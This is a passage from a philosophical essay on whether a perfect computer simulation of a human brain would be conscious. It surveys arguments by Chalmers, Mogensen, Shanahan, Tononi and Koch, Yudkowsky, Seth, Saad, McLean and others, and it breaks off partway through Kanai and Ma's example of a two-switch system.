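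Some people are badly wrong about their own experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but believe they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients' ways of forming beliefs are impaired, whereas Joe's work as well as anyone's. According to Mogensen, Block thinks this answer begs the question. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions normally, but someone who thinks consciousness depends on more than function can say that Joe's introspection is misfiring. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs to support his assumption about introspection better, though Mogensen would not be surprised if someone managed to do so.

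The argument also applies to materials other than silicon. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who take over one another's tasks and keep written records until a single clerk does all the work. He accepts that the whole system has experiences if the marks on paper still have the brain's causal organisation, although the clerk does not share them. He would say the same of the pencil-and-paper Simone, on the same condition.

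### Dancing qualia

At best, the fading qualia argument shows that a functional duplicate has some experience. The duplicate might still see blue where the original sees red. The systems between them could then see intermediate colours without being badly wrong about their experiences, as Joe is. Chalmers has a separate argument against this possibility.

Suppose that Chalmers sees a red apple as red and his silicon duplicate sees it as blue. Between them is a series of systems in which surgeons have replaced 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the brain with silicon. Nobody could get from red to blue in ten unnoticeable steps, so two neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that he is one of these two and that the other, Bill, sees blue. They differ only in that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons.

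The surgeons install a copy of Bill's circuit in Chalmers's head as a backup, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the silicon circuit to the rest of his brain. When they flip the switch, Chalmers becomes almost exactly like Bill, so his experience of the apple changes from red to blue. When they flip it back, his experience changes back to red. But because the two circuits do the same job, he does not jump, say anything or judge that the colour has changed. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could pay full attention to such a large change and not notice it. If this were possible, he adds, it might be happening to everyone all the time, because molecules in our neurons constantly change in ways that do not affect their function.

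The same method works against unconscious duplicates, except that experience would switch between vivid and dull. Chalmers at first thought this argument stronger than fading qualia, but according to Mogensen he has since reversed that ranking. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima reject the argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*.

The argument's treatment of memory may be a weakness. To notice that a colour has changed, a person has to compare it with the colour they remember. Özkural thinks that a simulated brain would re-enact its memories in its new medium, and so could not remember what its experience used to be like. If the switched circuit also helps Chalmers remember colours, he will remember the apple as having always been blue, so his failure to notice a change is less surprising.

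Özkural himself believes that a simulation would probably have experience with a different "texture", organised like ours but made of different physical states. He bases this partly on pan-experientialism, the view that every physical system has some experience. If he is right, M is still true, and the simulated Simone is right that she is conscious. She is wrong only if she says that her experience feels exactly as it did before.

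The dancing qualia argument also has trouble with systems that run at very different speeds. A circuit that takes years to respond cannot replace part of a working brain, so nobody could use the switch to test the pencil-and-paper Simone directly. Chalmers replies that one could test a sped-up version. The only remaining possibility would then be that speed by itself changes experience, which he considers arbitrary.

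Even if both arguments succeed, they establish a law of nature, not a logical truth. Chalmers finds no contradiction in the description of Joe or of a person whose colour experiences change without their noticing. He rejects both cases because we learn from experience that rational people who pay attention are generally right about what they are experiencing, and both cases conflict with this. It could be false in a world with different laws.

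### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen tries to describe the replacement series so that Robot is unconscious but nobody is ever in Joe's position. He supposes that an experience is a particular pattern of brain activity, much as water is H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. There is presumably no exact number of neurons that a network must have to count as a brain. So in the middle of the series, it is indeterminate whether the system has a brain, and therefore whether it has the original experience.

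He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is still there, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, Joe never has a duller experience in place of the original one.

Let X₁ to Xₙ be the systems in the series, and let E be the original experience. "Xᵢ has E" is true at the beginning, false at the end and neither true nor false in the middle, where it becomes less true with each replacement. It is not true of any particular i that Xᵢ has E and Xᵢ₊₁ does not, so no single replacement makes E suddenly disappear. No system has a faded version of E either. This is consistent with Chalmers's principle that conscious beings are usually right about their experiences, because the principle does not apply to Joe, who is not determinately conscious.

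This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, have the intuition that it has none. Mogensen replies that consciousness presumably evolved through many small changes, so it would be very hard to believe that it had an exact first moment. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious comes close to begging the question against anyone who identifies consciousness with brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

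Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, a single replacement would end the experience. Mogensen tries to make this less strange by imagining that he writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in ever fainter pencil. The socks it describes stay bright yellow until no sentence is left on the page. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience might weaken while the experience still represents a bright, noisy game, until nothing is left to represent it.

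The order in which the surgeons replace the neurons causes a further problem. Suppose they first replace all the neurons that encode visual information. Joe would then presumably hear the crowd and see nothing, while insisting that he sees the players. Chalmers finds this sort of error absurd. To avoid it, Mogensen needs *neural holism*, the view that activity in part of the brain is conscious only as part of a larger pattern that makes up the person's whole experience. Joe's overall pattern still includes visual information, now carried by chips. If it is unclear whether this pattern counts as brain activity, it is equally unclear whether Joe hears anything.

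Mogensen derives neural holism from a similar view about experience, which Chalmers accepts with some caveats. Theories like Victor Lamme's give one reason to reject neural holism, because they hold that local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience, even if the person cannot report it. But if Lamme is right, what people experience can differ from what they introspect, even when their brains are healthy, so Chalmers's assumption about introspection is doubtful even without holism.

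Mogensen's reply seems to show that Chalmers has not refuted biological theories of consciousness in general. It may also work against the dancing qualia argument, since flipping the switch would never take a person from one definite experience to another. A drawback of the reply is that if surgeons gave a woman a silicon visual system and left the rest of her brain alone, it might be neither true nor false that she could hear music or feel pain. The fading qualia argument also still has force against anyone who rejects holism but trusts introspection, a combination that Mogensen does not rule out.

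His reply does not remove the original conflict either. Mogensen allows, for the sake of argument, that Robot would wrongly insist that it is conscious. So even if nobody is ever in Joe's position, Chalmers still has to explain why he can trust his own judgement when Robot's is false.

### Twin Tononi

Shanahan uses the same replacement procedure to create his digital duplicate of Tononi. In Chalmers's version, the chips keep much the same connections as the neurons had, including the physical feedback loops that seem necessary for a high level of integrated information. Shanahan therefore has tiny robots digitise each neuron's inputs and send them to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and returns its outputs. Once two connected neurons are both in the computer, it simulates their connection too, and the robots between them are no longer needed. Eventually the whole brain is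 a program on a computer. This also brings the argument closer to S, which is about a simulation rather than a network of silicon neurons.

Experimenters perform the procedure without Tononi's knowledge. The resulting Twin Tononi still defends integrated information theory, rejects functionalism and insists that he is conscious. Then the experimenters show him a scan of his head. His neurons are inactive, and a simulation is producing everything he says and does.

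Shanahan gives Twin Tononi three options. He can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Refusing to believe the scan would be unreasonable, since it is accurate. He is unlikely to stop claiming to be conscious, because he is as certain that he is conscious as the real Tononi is. So he will have to give up his objection to functionalism. If the real Tononi and Koch want to keep theirs, they must say that Twin Tononi, their former ally, is a zombie who is wrong about his own consciousness.

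The twin's change of mind shows that someone who is certain of being conscious and learns that he is a simulation will probably give up the theory that simulations are unconscious. The real Tononi can keep both beliefs only because he has not had to choose between them. The change of mind does not show that the twin is conscious, because the real Tononi, who is conscious by anyone's standards, might react in the same way to a convincing forgery of the scan.

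Shanahan then makes the procedure reversible. The experimenters turn Tononi into his twin, torture him without telling him that he is a simulation, and then reactivate his neurons, adjusted to match the changes in the simulation. According to integrated information theory, nobody felt any pain. But the restored Tononi remembers agony and complains about it. Even after the experimenters explain what happened, he can say that his memories are false but that having them is horrible enough.

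As an apology, they offer him $10,000 to go through it again. This time they will erase the memory of the torture before waking his neurons, so he will feel no pain, according to his theory, and remember none. Shanahan doubts that even the theory's most committed supporter, in great need of money, would accept.

A refusal would show that Tononi was less sure than his theory seems to require that the simulation is unconscious. It would not prove that the simulation feels pain, since someone who thought there was only a one in ten chance of real agony could sensibly turn down the money. The false memories are more troubling, because if the restored Tononi can vividly remember pain that nobody felt, then remembering a past experience, such as eating breakfast, does not prove that he was conscious at the time.

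### What causes the claim to be conscious

Shanahan thinks that a person can legitimately claim to know they are conscious only if their consciousness helps cause the claim. If integrated information theory is right, a high level of integrated information (Φ) would therefore have to help cause it. He describes a machine in which Φ does help cause the claim. The machine can calculate the Φ of any system, including itself, and when it finds that its own Φ is high, it announces that it is conscious. If engineers replaced its parts with digital ones that did the same job but gave it a low Φ, it would measure itself again and correctly announce that it was not conscious. Φ plays no such part in people's claims, as Shanahan says of Tononi and his twin.

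Tononi and Koch have a possible reply in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a paper on free will written with several colleagues. It distinguishes predicting an event from causing it. If two identical rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment, the fall of a domino in one row predicts the fall of the next domino in both rows, but causes only the one in its own row. So being able to predict Tononi and his twin in the same way, step by step, does not mean that the same kind of cause is at work in both.

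The paper also holds that only things that exist for themselves, as conscious beings do, can properly be causes. If I decide to raise my hand, my conscious decision is the cause. If a burst of activity in my spinal cord raises it while I am deeply asleep, the cause is spread among many tiny entities, none of which is me. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer running a brain simulation would also break up into many small systems with low Φ. They could therefore say that a single conscious being causes the real Tononi's claim, while his twin's claim has no such cause. On this view, Φ measures what causes the claim, so Shanahan is wrong to leave Φ out of the causal explanation.

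This reply requires a good deal of metaphysics, including the paper's claim that the neurons that support my experience do not exist in addition to it. But the reply does show that Tononi's consciousness could cause his claim even though his twin would make the same claim without it, just as fluid produces the results of Block's hydraulic computer even though an electronic computer could produce the same results. Shanahan can answer that nobody could tell from the results alone whether fluid or electricity produced them, and that Tononi is in the same position if he has only his own certainty to go on.

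Shanahan admits that functionalism has a similar problem, because people have no more access to their brain's functional organisation than to its Φ. But functionalists have one advantage, because if they are right, any functional duplicate of a conscious person is right when it says it is conscious. A simulation therefore cannot be an example of the same process producing a false claim.

### The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle

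Yudkowsky's main argument against philosophical zombies is that consciousness helps cause our talk about it, so removing it would change some physical events. In *The Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle* (April 2008), he asks how far this argument extends. Suppose somebody across the room says that flipping a switch will end your consciousness without affecting your brain. Yudkowsky thinks you should not believe them, because after the flip you would talk about your consciousness for exactly the same reasons as before. So if you are conscious now, you would still be conscious then.

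A real switch does have some effect on your brain, if only through gravity. Yudkowsky calculates that a one-gram switch ten metres away accelerates your particles by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second squared. That is far less than the random jostling of molecules at body temperature, which does not make your consciousness come and go. So his principle is that you should not expect a change to end your consciousness if it leaves the causes of your talk about consciousness almost exactly as they were.

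The principle rules out your consciousness disappearing while whatever makes you talk about it stays the same. It does not make talking about consciousness the same thing as being conscious. Yudkowsky allows that an unconscious chatbot could remix what people have said about consciousness, because its talk would have different causes.

He then applies it to functional duplicates. A character named Albert proposes to replace every neuron in a person's head with a tiny robot that has the same connections, responses and ways of learning. Each robot takes over between one signal and the next, and affects the rest of the brain less than ordinary thermal noise does. Albert concludes that the person will still be conscious. Bernice objects that the robots would be a new, unconscious cause of the same talk. Charles accepts that somebody would be conscious afterwards, but thinks it would be a different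 person, because the robots have replaced the original cause.

Yudkowsky sides with Albert but leaves his reasons for later posts, and the argument has a gap here. The distant switch barely changes the brain, whereas the robots replace every neuron and only their effects on behaviour are small. To conclude that the cause of the person's talk is still there, Albert has to assume that this cause is the pattern in which the parts affect one another, and not the neurons or something that happens inside them.

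One reason to accept this assumption is that whatever goes on inside a neuron can affect what a person says only through the neuron's effects on other cells, and the robots reproduce all of those effects. But something can be a cause even if a substitute would have had the same effects. Someone who thinks consciousness is a chemical process in neurons can therefore agree with Yudkowsky that it causes us to talk about consciousness, and still say that the robots get rid of it.

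### What a faithful copy has to preserve

Yudkowsky does not think that matching behaviour is enough for consciousness. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, the sequel to his post, he considers a lookup table that lists a response to every possible input. A table just for conversations of twenty remarks, each with ten words from an 850-word vocabulary, would need about 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. A complete table for a human brain could make a body write philosophy papers about consciousness, but he does not think the table would be conscious.

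He asks instead where the table came from. If somebody worked out its entries by running a computational model of a brain, a conscious process explains the table's output, and the table is like a mobile phone that transmits someone else's words. He thinks anyone who traces talk about consciousness to its source will generally find consciousness there.

This doesn't settle the question about Simone, however. If scientists scan her brain to build the simulation, anyone who traces the simulation's words back far enough will find a conscious woman, even if the simulation is as unconscious as the phone. Yudkowsky thinks that running the model to fill in the table would itself create conscious people. But functionalists need to establish this claim, and the origin of the words does not establish it.

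Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what separates a simulation that would be conscious from a mere table. They had previously defined a system's functional states by how it would respond to every possible series of future inputs. Suppose b(x, w) is the output a system gives if it starts in state x and receives the series of inputs w. Then x and y are the same functional state if b(x, w) = b(y, w) for every w. For example, a ticket machine is in the same functional state after two fifty-pence coins as after a pound coin if it would respond in the same way to all later inputs.

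A complete lookup table also passes this test, because only outputs count. Kanai and Ma now think the definition has to include the system's internal mechanisms. Interfering with corresponding parts of the brain and the simulation should produce corresponding changes in their other parts, not just in their behaviour. The corresponding states must also be real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next, not labels an observer has placed on it. This definition is stricter than Chalmers's requirement that a duplicate share the brain's causal dependencies, because it also specifies where the states must come from.

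From this they conclude that if consciousness depends only on a system's internal causal and computational structure, any system with the same structure has the same conscious properties, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that every brain simulation would have this structure, or that any present computer does. An atom-by-atom simulation of Simone could lack this structure if its "atoms" were only an observer's way of reading the computer's memory.

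The conclusion will not persuade anyone who rejects the condition, which is a form of functionalism. But it does rule out arguing that a simulated brain is not conscious merely because it is a simulation. According to Kanai and Ma, anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must identify something relevant to consciousness that the brain has and the simulation lacks. Tononi and Koch accept that burden and propose integrated information.

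## The view that a faithful simulation could lack consciousness

People who accept C and S but deny that the simulation is conscious all reject the parity principle, but they disagree about which difference between brain and computer justifies rejecting it. Searle appeals to the brain's biology, Tononi and Koch to the physical connections among its parts, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth to the fact that the brain is alive. Others say only that there may be such a difference, which is enough to leave M undecided.

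### Simulated storms and planned routes

Searle compares a simulated brain to a simulated storm. A weather program can track every raindrop without making anything wet. Kanai and Ma list similar cases, such as a simulated furnace that doesn't heat a room and a simulated stomach that doesn't digest food. In each case the computer represents a process without carrying it out, and Searle thinks the same is true of a computer that simulates a conscious brain.

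Mark O'Brien, the defender of computationalism, replies that simulating a physical thing doesn't produce it, but simulating an abstract thing seems to. If a program simulates a flight to Paris, nobody travels, but the route it works out is a real route that a pilot could fly. Similarly, when a computer simulates a pocket calculator and adds 17 to 25, it produces the actual sum, 42.

Anything that specifies the places on a route and their order specifies the route, but a program that simulates rain produces no rain, because it contains no water. Consciousness is like the route if it consists only of relations among states, as functionalists believe, and like the rain if those relations must also hold among things of a particular kind. Neither comparison settles which view is right, and each mostly persuades people who already accept its conclusion.

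Some of what a brain does is clearly like the route. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) treats intelligence as what a system can do, and consciousness as whether being that system feels like anything. If the simulated Simone solves a crossword, the crossword is solved, so her intelligence is as real as the original's. Seth thinks people often infer consciousness from intelligence because they regard both as distinctively human. If he is right, the simulated Simone's fluent answers will make her seem conscious whether or not she is.

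Kanai and Ma point out that simulated water can do inside its own world what water does in ours. A virtual body can float in it and virtual salt can dissolve in it, so a simulated storm does make simulated things wet. This point helps less with consciousness, because a character in a novel can also be wet, or even in pain, but only in the story. The question about the simulated Simone is whether she is conscious in the way that a reader of the novel is.

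### Integrated information theory

In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch make Searle's point using the example of a giant star. Simulating the star does not bend space-time around the computer, because only real mass does that. They think consciousness likewise requires real integrated information.

Proponents of integrated information theory begin with experience and ask what a physical system must be like to have it. Every experience, they say, exists for whoever has it, has a structure, differs from other possible experiences, forms a unified whole and has definite borders. As an example of unity, someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has a single experience of it rather than separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON". Φ measures how unified a physical system is in this way.

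To find a system's Φ, one starts with the present states of its parts, such as whether each neuron is firing. Each part's state limits what other parts could have been doing a moment ago and what they are likely to do next. For instance, if an exclusive-or gate is on now, exactly one of its two inputs must have been on a moment ago. The parts, alone and in combination, place a structure of such limits on the system's past and future. Φ is the smallest change to this structure that cutting the system in two can make. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero, because the system as a whole does nothing beyond what its pieces do separately.

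Φ therefore depends on what the parts of a system can do to one another, as well as on what they are doing. According to Tononi and Koch, a silent neuron can contribute to consciousness because its silence also limits what the other neurons could have been doing. If a drug makes the same neuron unable to fire, it stops contributing, even though it is just as silent. So under the theory, two systems can go through the same activity while only one is conscious.

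A set of parts is conscious only if its Φ is higher than that of any set that overlaps with it. Tononi and Koch call such a set a complex. When two people talk, their brains together have some integrated information, but each brain has far more by itself, so each person has an experience but the pair does not. In one of their diagrams, five small groups of parts are complexes with a Φ of 0.19 each, while the system containing all five is not a complex because its Φ is only 0.03.

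The theory explains some puzzling facts about the brain. The cerebellum contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, but patients who lose nearly all of it do not complain that their consciousness has diminished. Tononi and Koch attribute this to the cerebellum's low Φ, which they explain by its being made of small modules that work largely independently. They also cite experiments in which researchers stimulated the cortex with a magnetic pulse. In conscious people the pulse set off a complex pattern of activity across much of the cortex, while in deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response stayed local or became uniform.

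### Why a computer would have a low Φ

To tell whether a computer is conscious, Tononi and Koch would examine its transistors and wires, not the neurons it simulates. The simulated brain may have a high simulated Φ, but they regard this as no more real than the mass of a simulated star. They suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes of low Φ, because each transistor exchanges signals with only a few others. These complexes would work on the very short time scale of the computer's clock. Loading a different program changes which transistors are on, but not how they are connected, so the theory's supporters expect the same result even for a flawless simulation of a brain.

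In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall, Tononi, Koch and colleagues applied integrated information theory to pairs of small systems built from simple on-off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer that simulated the other with full functional equivalence. The theory implies that the two are not equivalent in experience, whatever function the simulated system performs. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious about people. They conclude that a computer could simulate our behaviour, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain", without replicating our experience.

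*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes a similar example of three small machines that count coins. The machines give the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of overall states, but their parts form different complexes.

Tononi and Koch also discuss networks in which signals only move forward. Such a network has zero Φ, but for a limited number of time steps it can match the inputs and outputs of any network with feedback loops. It could therefore talk exactly as Simone does and experience nothing. This example does not bear on the parity principle, because the network's internal states would not play the same roles as Simone's. It would not be a functional duplicate of her, so a functionalist can agree that it would be unconscious.

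According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Chalmers has publicly asked why integrated information theory implies that computers with a standard design cannot be conscious. The basic reason is that Φ depends on physical connections, not on whatever runs "virtually" at a higher level. But Tononi and Koch allow higher levels to count in the brain. They think the units relevant to human consciousness are probably neurons over a tenth of a second, not molecules over a billionth of a second. This raises the question of why a large group of transistors that does the work of one neuron could not also be a unit.

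Kanai and Ma make this objection. They argue that choosing the hardware elements as the units describes the computer from the outside, as an engineer would, whereas the theory is supposed to start from the system's own organisation. Some combination of elements might capture that organisation better. They also question the rule that a system can be conscious at only one grain. Without that rule, the simulated neurons might support an experience even if the transistors had a higher Φ.

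Tononi and Koch can answer that their rule applies to brains too, and that it prevents us from counting the same causes twice. But they admit that nobody can calculate Φ precisely for a realistic system, so their claim about computers is a prediction rather than a measurement.

### Neuromorphic hardware and strange consequences

The theory does not require a conscious system to be biological. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) calls the theory "substrate-agnostic", meaning that it applies to any system whose parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. In a note, Tononi and Koch say that a neuromorphic copy of the human brain might one day approximate our level of consciousness. Neuromorphic hardware has physical parts that behave and connect like neurons, so it does not need a program to represent them.

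Suppose engineers copy Simone's brain twice, once as a program on an ordinary computer and once in neuromorphic hardware. Both copies say that they are conscious, and for the same functional reasons. According to Tononi and Koch's theory, the copy on the ordinary computer experiences almost nothing, while the neuromorphic copy may be as conscious as Simone. Tononi and Koch could therefore accept that the silicon brain at the end of Chalmers's replacement series is conscious, but deny that Twin Tononi is, because his neurons exist only in a program. They reject the parity principle because of how computers are built, not because computers are made of silicon.

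The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the theory finds consciousness in the wrong places. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he summarises his argument that the theory implies a simple circuit for decoding an error-correcting code would, if large enough, be far more conscious than any human. Tononi sent him a 14-page rebuttal. Tononi and Koch are willing to accept some strange results, such as that a light sensor connected to a single bit of memory has a minimal experience. They compare this to the heat that matter still contains one degree above absolute zero. Accepting such results makes it hard for them to reject functionalism on the grounds that it attributes consciousness to strange things.

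They would rather judge theories by how well they explain human consciousness, then apply the best one to cases we cannot check. Physicists similarly inferred the existence of black holes from general relativity. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) also expects the dispute with functionalism to depend on which theory better explains human consciousness, not on how sophisticated machines become.

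This is a reasonable method, but human brains may not supply the evidence it needs. When people fall into a dreamless sleep, their Φ presumably drops, but so does their brain's ability to do many of the things functionalists care about. If the two change together, an experiment can't show which of them consciousness depends on. Saad (2024), in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, makes a similar point about biology. Even if consciousness always accompanied a certain neural state in humans, it might also accompany the function that state performs, and something other than a neuron might perform that function.

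### Biological views

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not think that life must be carbon-based or involve a vital force. He also does not rule out conscious machines. He thinks digital computers are unlikely to become conscious as they are developing now, but that consciousness is more plausible in machines that become more like brains or living things.

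Some of what living things do requires particular materials. Seth mentions digestion, blood circulation and metabolism. A computer can simulate metabolism in great detail without using any food. If consciousness depends on metabolism, the simulated Simone is missing something, just as the simulated storm is.

Timing could also matter. Seth points out that in a digital computation only the order of the steps matters, not how long they take. A program can record that one neuron fired two milliseconds after another, but the computer may take a microsecond or a week to get from the first event to the second. If consciousness requires events to happen at certain speeds, a simulation could describe the brain's timing accurately and still lack consciousness because its own steps happen at different speeds. Chalmers would call such a requirement arbitrary. Someone who already thinks consciousness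 is a physical process might disagree, since many physical processes, such as explosions, depend on speed.

Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to say which of these features matters and what it contributes. They accept that if metabolism is essential to consciousness, a computer without it is not conscious. But the fact that brains are biological does not explain why consciousness requires biology. Brains also have a certain weight and colour, and nobody thinks a simulation must share those to be conscious.

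Saad asks what someone has to believe about biology to rule out consciousness in a machine. One candidate is biological reductionism, the view that every experience is identical to a biological state. Saad lists Block among the philosophers sympathetic to this view, but notes that several of them, including Block, have occasionally conceded that a non-biological system might be conscious. Reductionism implies that the simulated Simone is unconscious, but a weaker claim would be enough to rule out her consciousness. For example, a dualist can believe that experiences are not physical and that, under our laws of nature, only biological states produce them.

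A weaker candidate is that some biological state is always enough to produce the experience. This is still stronger than necessary, because experience might depend partly on biology and partly on something else. For instance, some philosophers think that what a person experiences depends on both their brain and the objects around them. Others might hold that consciousness depends only on functional organisation, but that nothing except a living brain could have the right organisation. Saad calls this a "tethering" view. Someone who holds it would keep the parity principle and reject S, at least for any simulation that was supposed to share the brain's organisation.

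Saad settles on the claim that, under the actual laws of nature, a system can have an experience only if it has a biological state. He calls this the biological requirement. He doesn't defend it, but he argues that it follows from every view that rules out conscious machines purely on biological grounds. If the requirement is true and simulated cells are not biological, then M is false.

Even without the biological requirement, M could be false. Tononi and Koch reject the requirement but still deny that a computer simulating a brain would be conscious. Conversely, evidence that consciousness is closely tied to biological brains could make it more likely that a brain simulation is conscious. Saad imagines scientists discovering that consciousness requires a kind of feedback that, among nonliving candidates for consciousness, only machines that emulate brains have.

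Despite these disagreements, Seth, Block and Tononi wrote a joint article in *Nature* called *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, which is cited in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026). Seth and Tononi could still disagree about whether a neuromorphic brain that had a high Φ but was not alive would be conscious.

### McLean's two versions of computational functionalism

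Many people who doubt that a simulation would be conscious find the arguments for computational functionalism weak but have no rival theory. Euan McLean, who wrote a series of LessWrong posts on computational functionalism, went from about 80% confidence in it to about 30%. He takes it to mean that a system is conscious if and only if it runs the right program, and that the program determines every aspect of the experience.

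*Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, the post that concludes the series, separates two versions:

- **The practical version:** a simulation that captures the brain at some coarse grain, runs at normal speed and fits on a computer on Earth would have the same conscious experience as the brain.
- **The theoretical version:** a simulation that captures the physics of the brain perfectly, down to its atoms, would have the same conscious experience as the brain.

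McLean argues against the practical version on the grounds that brains do not have separate software and hardware. If the mind were a program, one could predict what happens next from some level of description between biophysics and behaviour, without looking at the details below it. Computers have such a level because engineers design them that way. McLean sees no reason for evolution to have produced one, since it would use energy and brains never need to download new programs. He also cites evidence that a neuron's firing depends on physical details such as the paths of neurotransmitter molecules.

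*Is the mind a program?* (McLean, 2024) sets out this argument at length, and several readers challenged it in the comments. Charlie Steiner replied that even computers don't meet the standard perfectly. His laptop had a wiring problem that affected its behaviour, though nobody would include it in an abstract model of a laptop. McLean agreed that it was a matter of degree. Seth Herd, who has worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, argued that if consciousness depended on all these details, people would lose it whenever they entered a magnetic field or their electrolytes were out of balance.

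Steven Byrnes thought the practical version was too easy to refute. If the manager of his building set the basement thermostat to 20.1°C instead of 20°C, Byrnes's brain would become very slightly warmer, a few synapses would behave differently, and he would soon be having different thoughts. But he would still be conscious and have the same kind of experience. A coarse simulation could differ from the original brain in the same harmless way. McLean had already told another reader that he was arguing only against the claim that the experience would be the same, and that whether a simulation could be conscious at all was a further question.

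So the argument against the practical version does not show that M is false or give a reason to reject the parity principle. If a coarse simulation leaves out details that affect how a person comes to judge that they are conscious, it does not reach that judgement by the same process, and the principle does not apply to it. S is about a simulation that includes all such details.

McLean argues that whether a physical system performs a certain computation depends on how somebody chooses to describe it, but whether the system is conscious does not. He concludes that consciousness cannot be a computation, however accurate the simulation is.

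McLean also criticises the arguments for functionalism. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that octopuses seem to feel pain although their nervous systems are very different from ours, which suggests that pain does not depend on a particular kind of brain. McLean asks how we know that octopus pain feels like human pain. If our only reason for thinking so is that both make an animal avoid harm, we are assuming that playing the same role is enough for having the same experience, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

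He takes a similar objection to the fading qualia argument from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. The argument is supposed to convince people who doubt that a silicon brain is conscious. But these doubters have no reason to trust what a half-silicon person says about their experience, since they would not trust an entirely silicon one.

McLean does not conclude that computers cannot be conscious, because that would require explaining what biology has that chips lack, and he does not claim to be able to. He also allows that function and consciousness may go together even if they are different things, because what something does limits what it can be made of, and he quotes the philosopher Rosa Cao's remark that Swiss cheese would make a terrible bicycle chain.

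### Simone on paper

The argument about the pencil-and-paper Simone also relies on the claim that computation depends on interpretation. The LessWrong writer who invented her in 2010 tried to explain why the computer had seemed conscious at first and the sheets of paper did not. The writer suggests that we imagine a simulated brain as glowing impulses travelling along neurons, when we should picture a huge number of logical operations scattered around a machine whose physical arrangement looks nothing like a brain. On this view, only an outside observer connects those operations with Simone, and someone who interpreted the same zeroes and ones differently might read them as a weather forecast for a nonexistent city.

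The writer guessed that consciousness requires a certain physical pattern of energy flow, which the brain has and the paper lacks. A reader asked what this pattern might be, and nobody in the discussion could say.

Other readers thought that the example depended on a misleading picture. One pointed out that the clerk would live through billions of years for every nanosecond of Simone's life. If we could speed the scene up until Simone talked at a normal pace, the clerk would be invisible and we would see torrents of paper constantly dividing and joining, which looks rather more like a brain. Another reader took the writer's complaint about summoning a mind with "graphite squiggles" and replaced the squiggles with blobs of protein exchanging electrical impulses. The new version sounded just as absurd, although we know that blobs of protein can produce a mind. The writer later partly admitted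 to this kind of incredulity.

One reader offered a better reason to treat the paper differently. A high voltage on a wire makes the next circuit respond, whereas a mark on paper has no effect unless somebody decides to act on it. The causal chain leading to Simone's "yes" therefore seems weaker on paper than in a computer. This physical difference is real, but it disappears if the clerk is reliable enough or if a machine does the writing. It also gives no reason to doubt that a computer simulation could be conscious.

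Vasco, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, has posted a more recent version of the argument. Digital computers perform only AND, OR and NOT operations, all of which a person can do by hand. So if a computer could be conscious, some set of handwritten operations could be too. Writing out one second of somebody's experience might take a thousand years, but the experience would still seem to last a second. Vasco does not see how any set of these operations could be conscious, and therefore rejects computational functionalism.

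The post gives two functionalist replies and an objection to each. A functionalist can say that weirdness is no guide to truth, since quantum mechanics is weird too. But then they can't dismiss rival theories, such as the view that everything is conscious, for being weird. Or they can add a condition that the paper fails to meet, such as that the computation must be concentrated enough in space and time. But this condition needs independent support, and it gives up part of functionalism's appeal, which was that only the organisation mattered.

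A commenter, Toby, asked Vasco to imagine that his brain had never existed and that someone had instead simulated all of his thoughts and remarks on paper. Toby found it harder to believe that Vasco would then never have been conscious than that the paper was conscious. Vasco answered that consciousness depends on how a system produces its outputs, and that paper could match a brain's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A lookup table, which Vasco also mentions, does lack the brain's internal workings. This is much less clear of Simone's simulation, because the clerk works through every interaction in her brain atom by atom.

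Even if we set aside incredulity, the pencil-and-paper case raises the worry that the marks count as Simone's brain only because somebody reads them that way. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) makes the same claim about every digital computer. He argues that manipulating symbols is not an intrinsic physical process, and concludes that AI can simulate consciousness but not instantiate it. Showing that he is wrong requires a way to tell whether an organisation is really in a machine or only in an observer's interpretation.

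### When a simulation also has the organisation

Kanai and Ma distinguish four relations that tend to be lumped together as "simulation". One system *simulates* another if an observer can interpret its states as standing for the other's states. It *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for every possible input, not only during one run. It *intrinsically realises* the computation if those states are also real divisions in the machine, in the sense described earlier. It *duplicates* another system if it also has the same physical make-up. Kanai and Ma think that consciousness requires more than simulation or implementation, but less than duplication.

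They illustrate this with a tiny system. It has two internal switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, an input u, and an output that is always equal to x. At each step the switches change according to two rules:

x(t+1) = y(t)

y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t)

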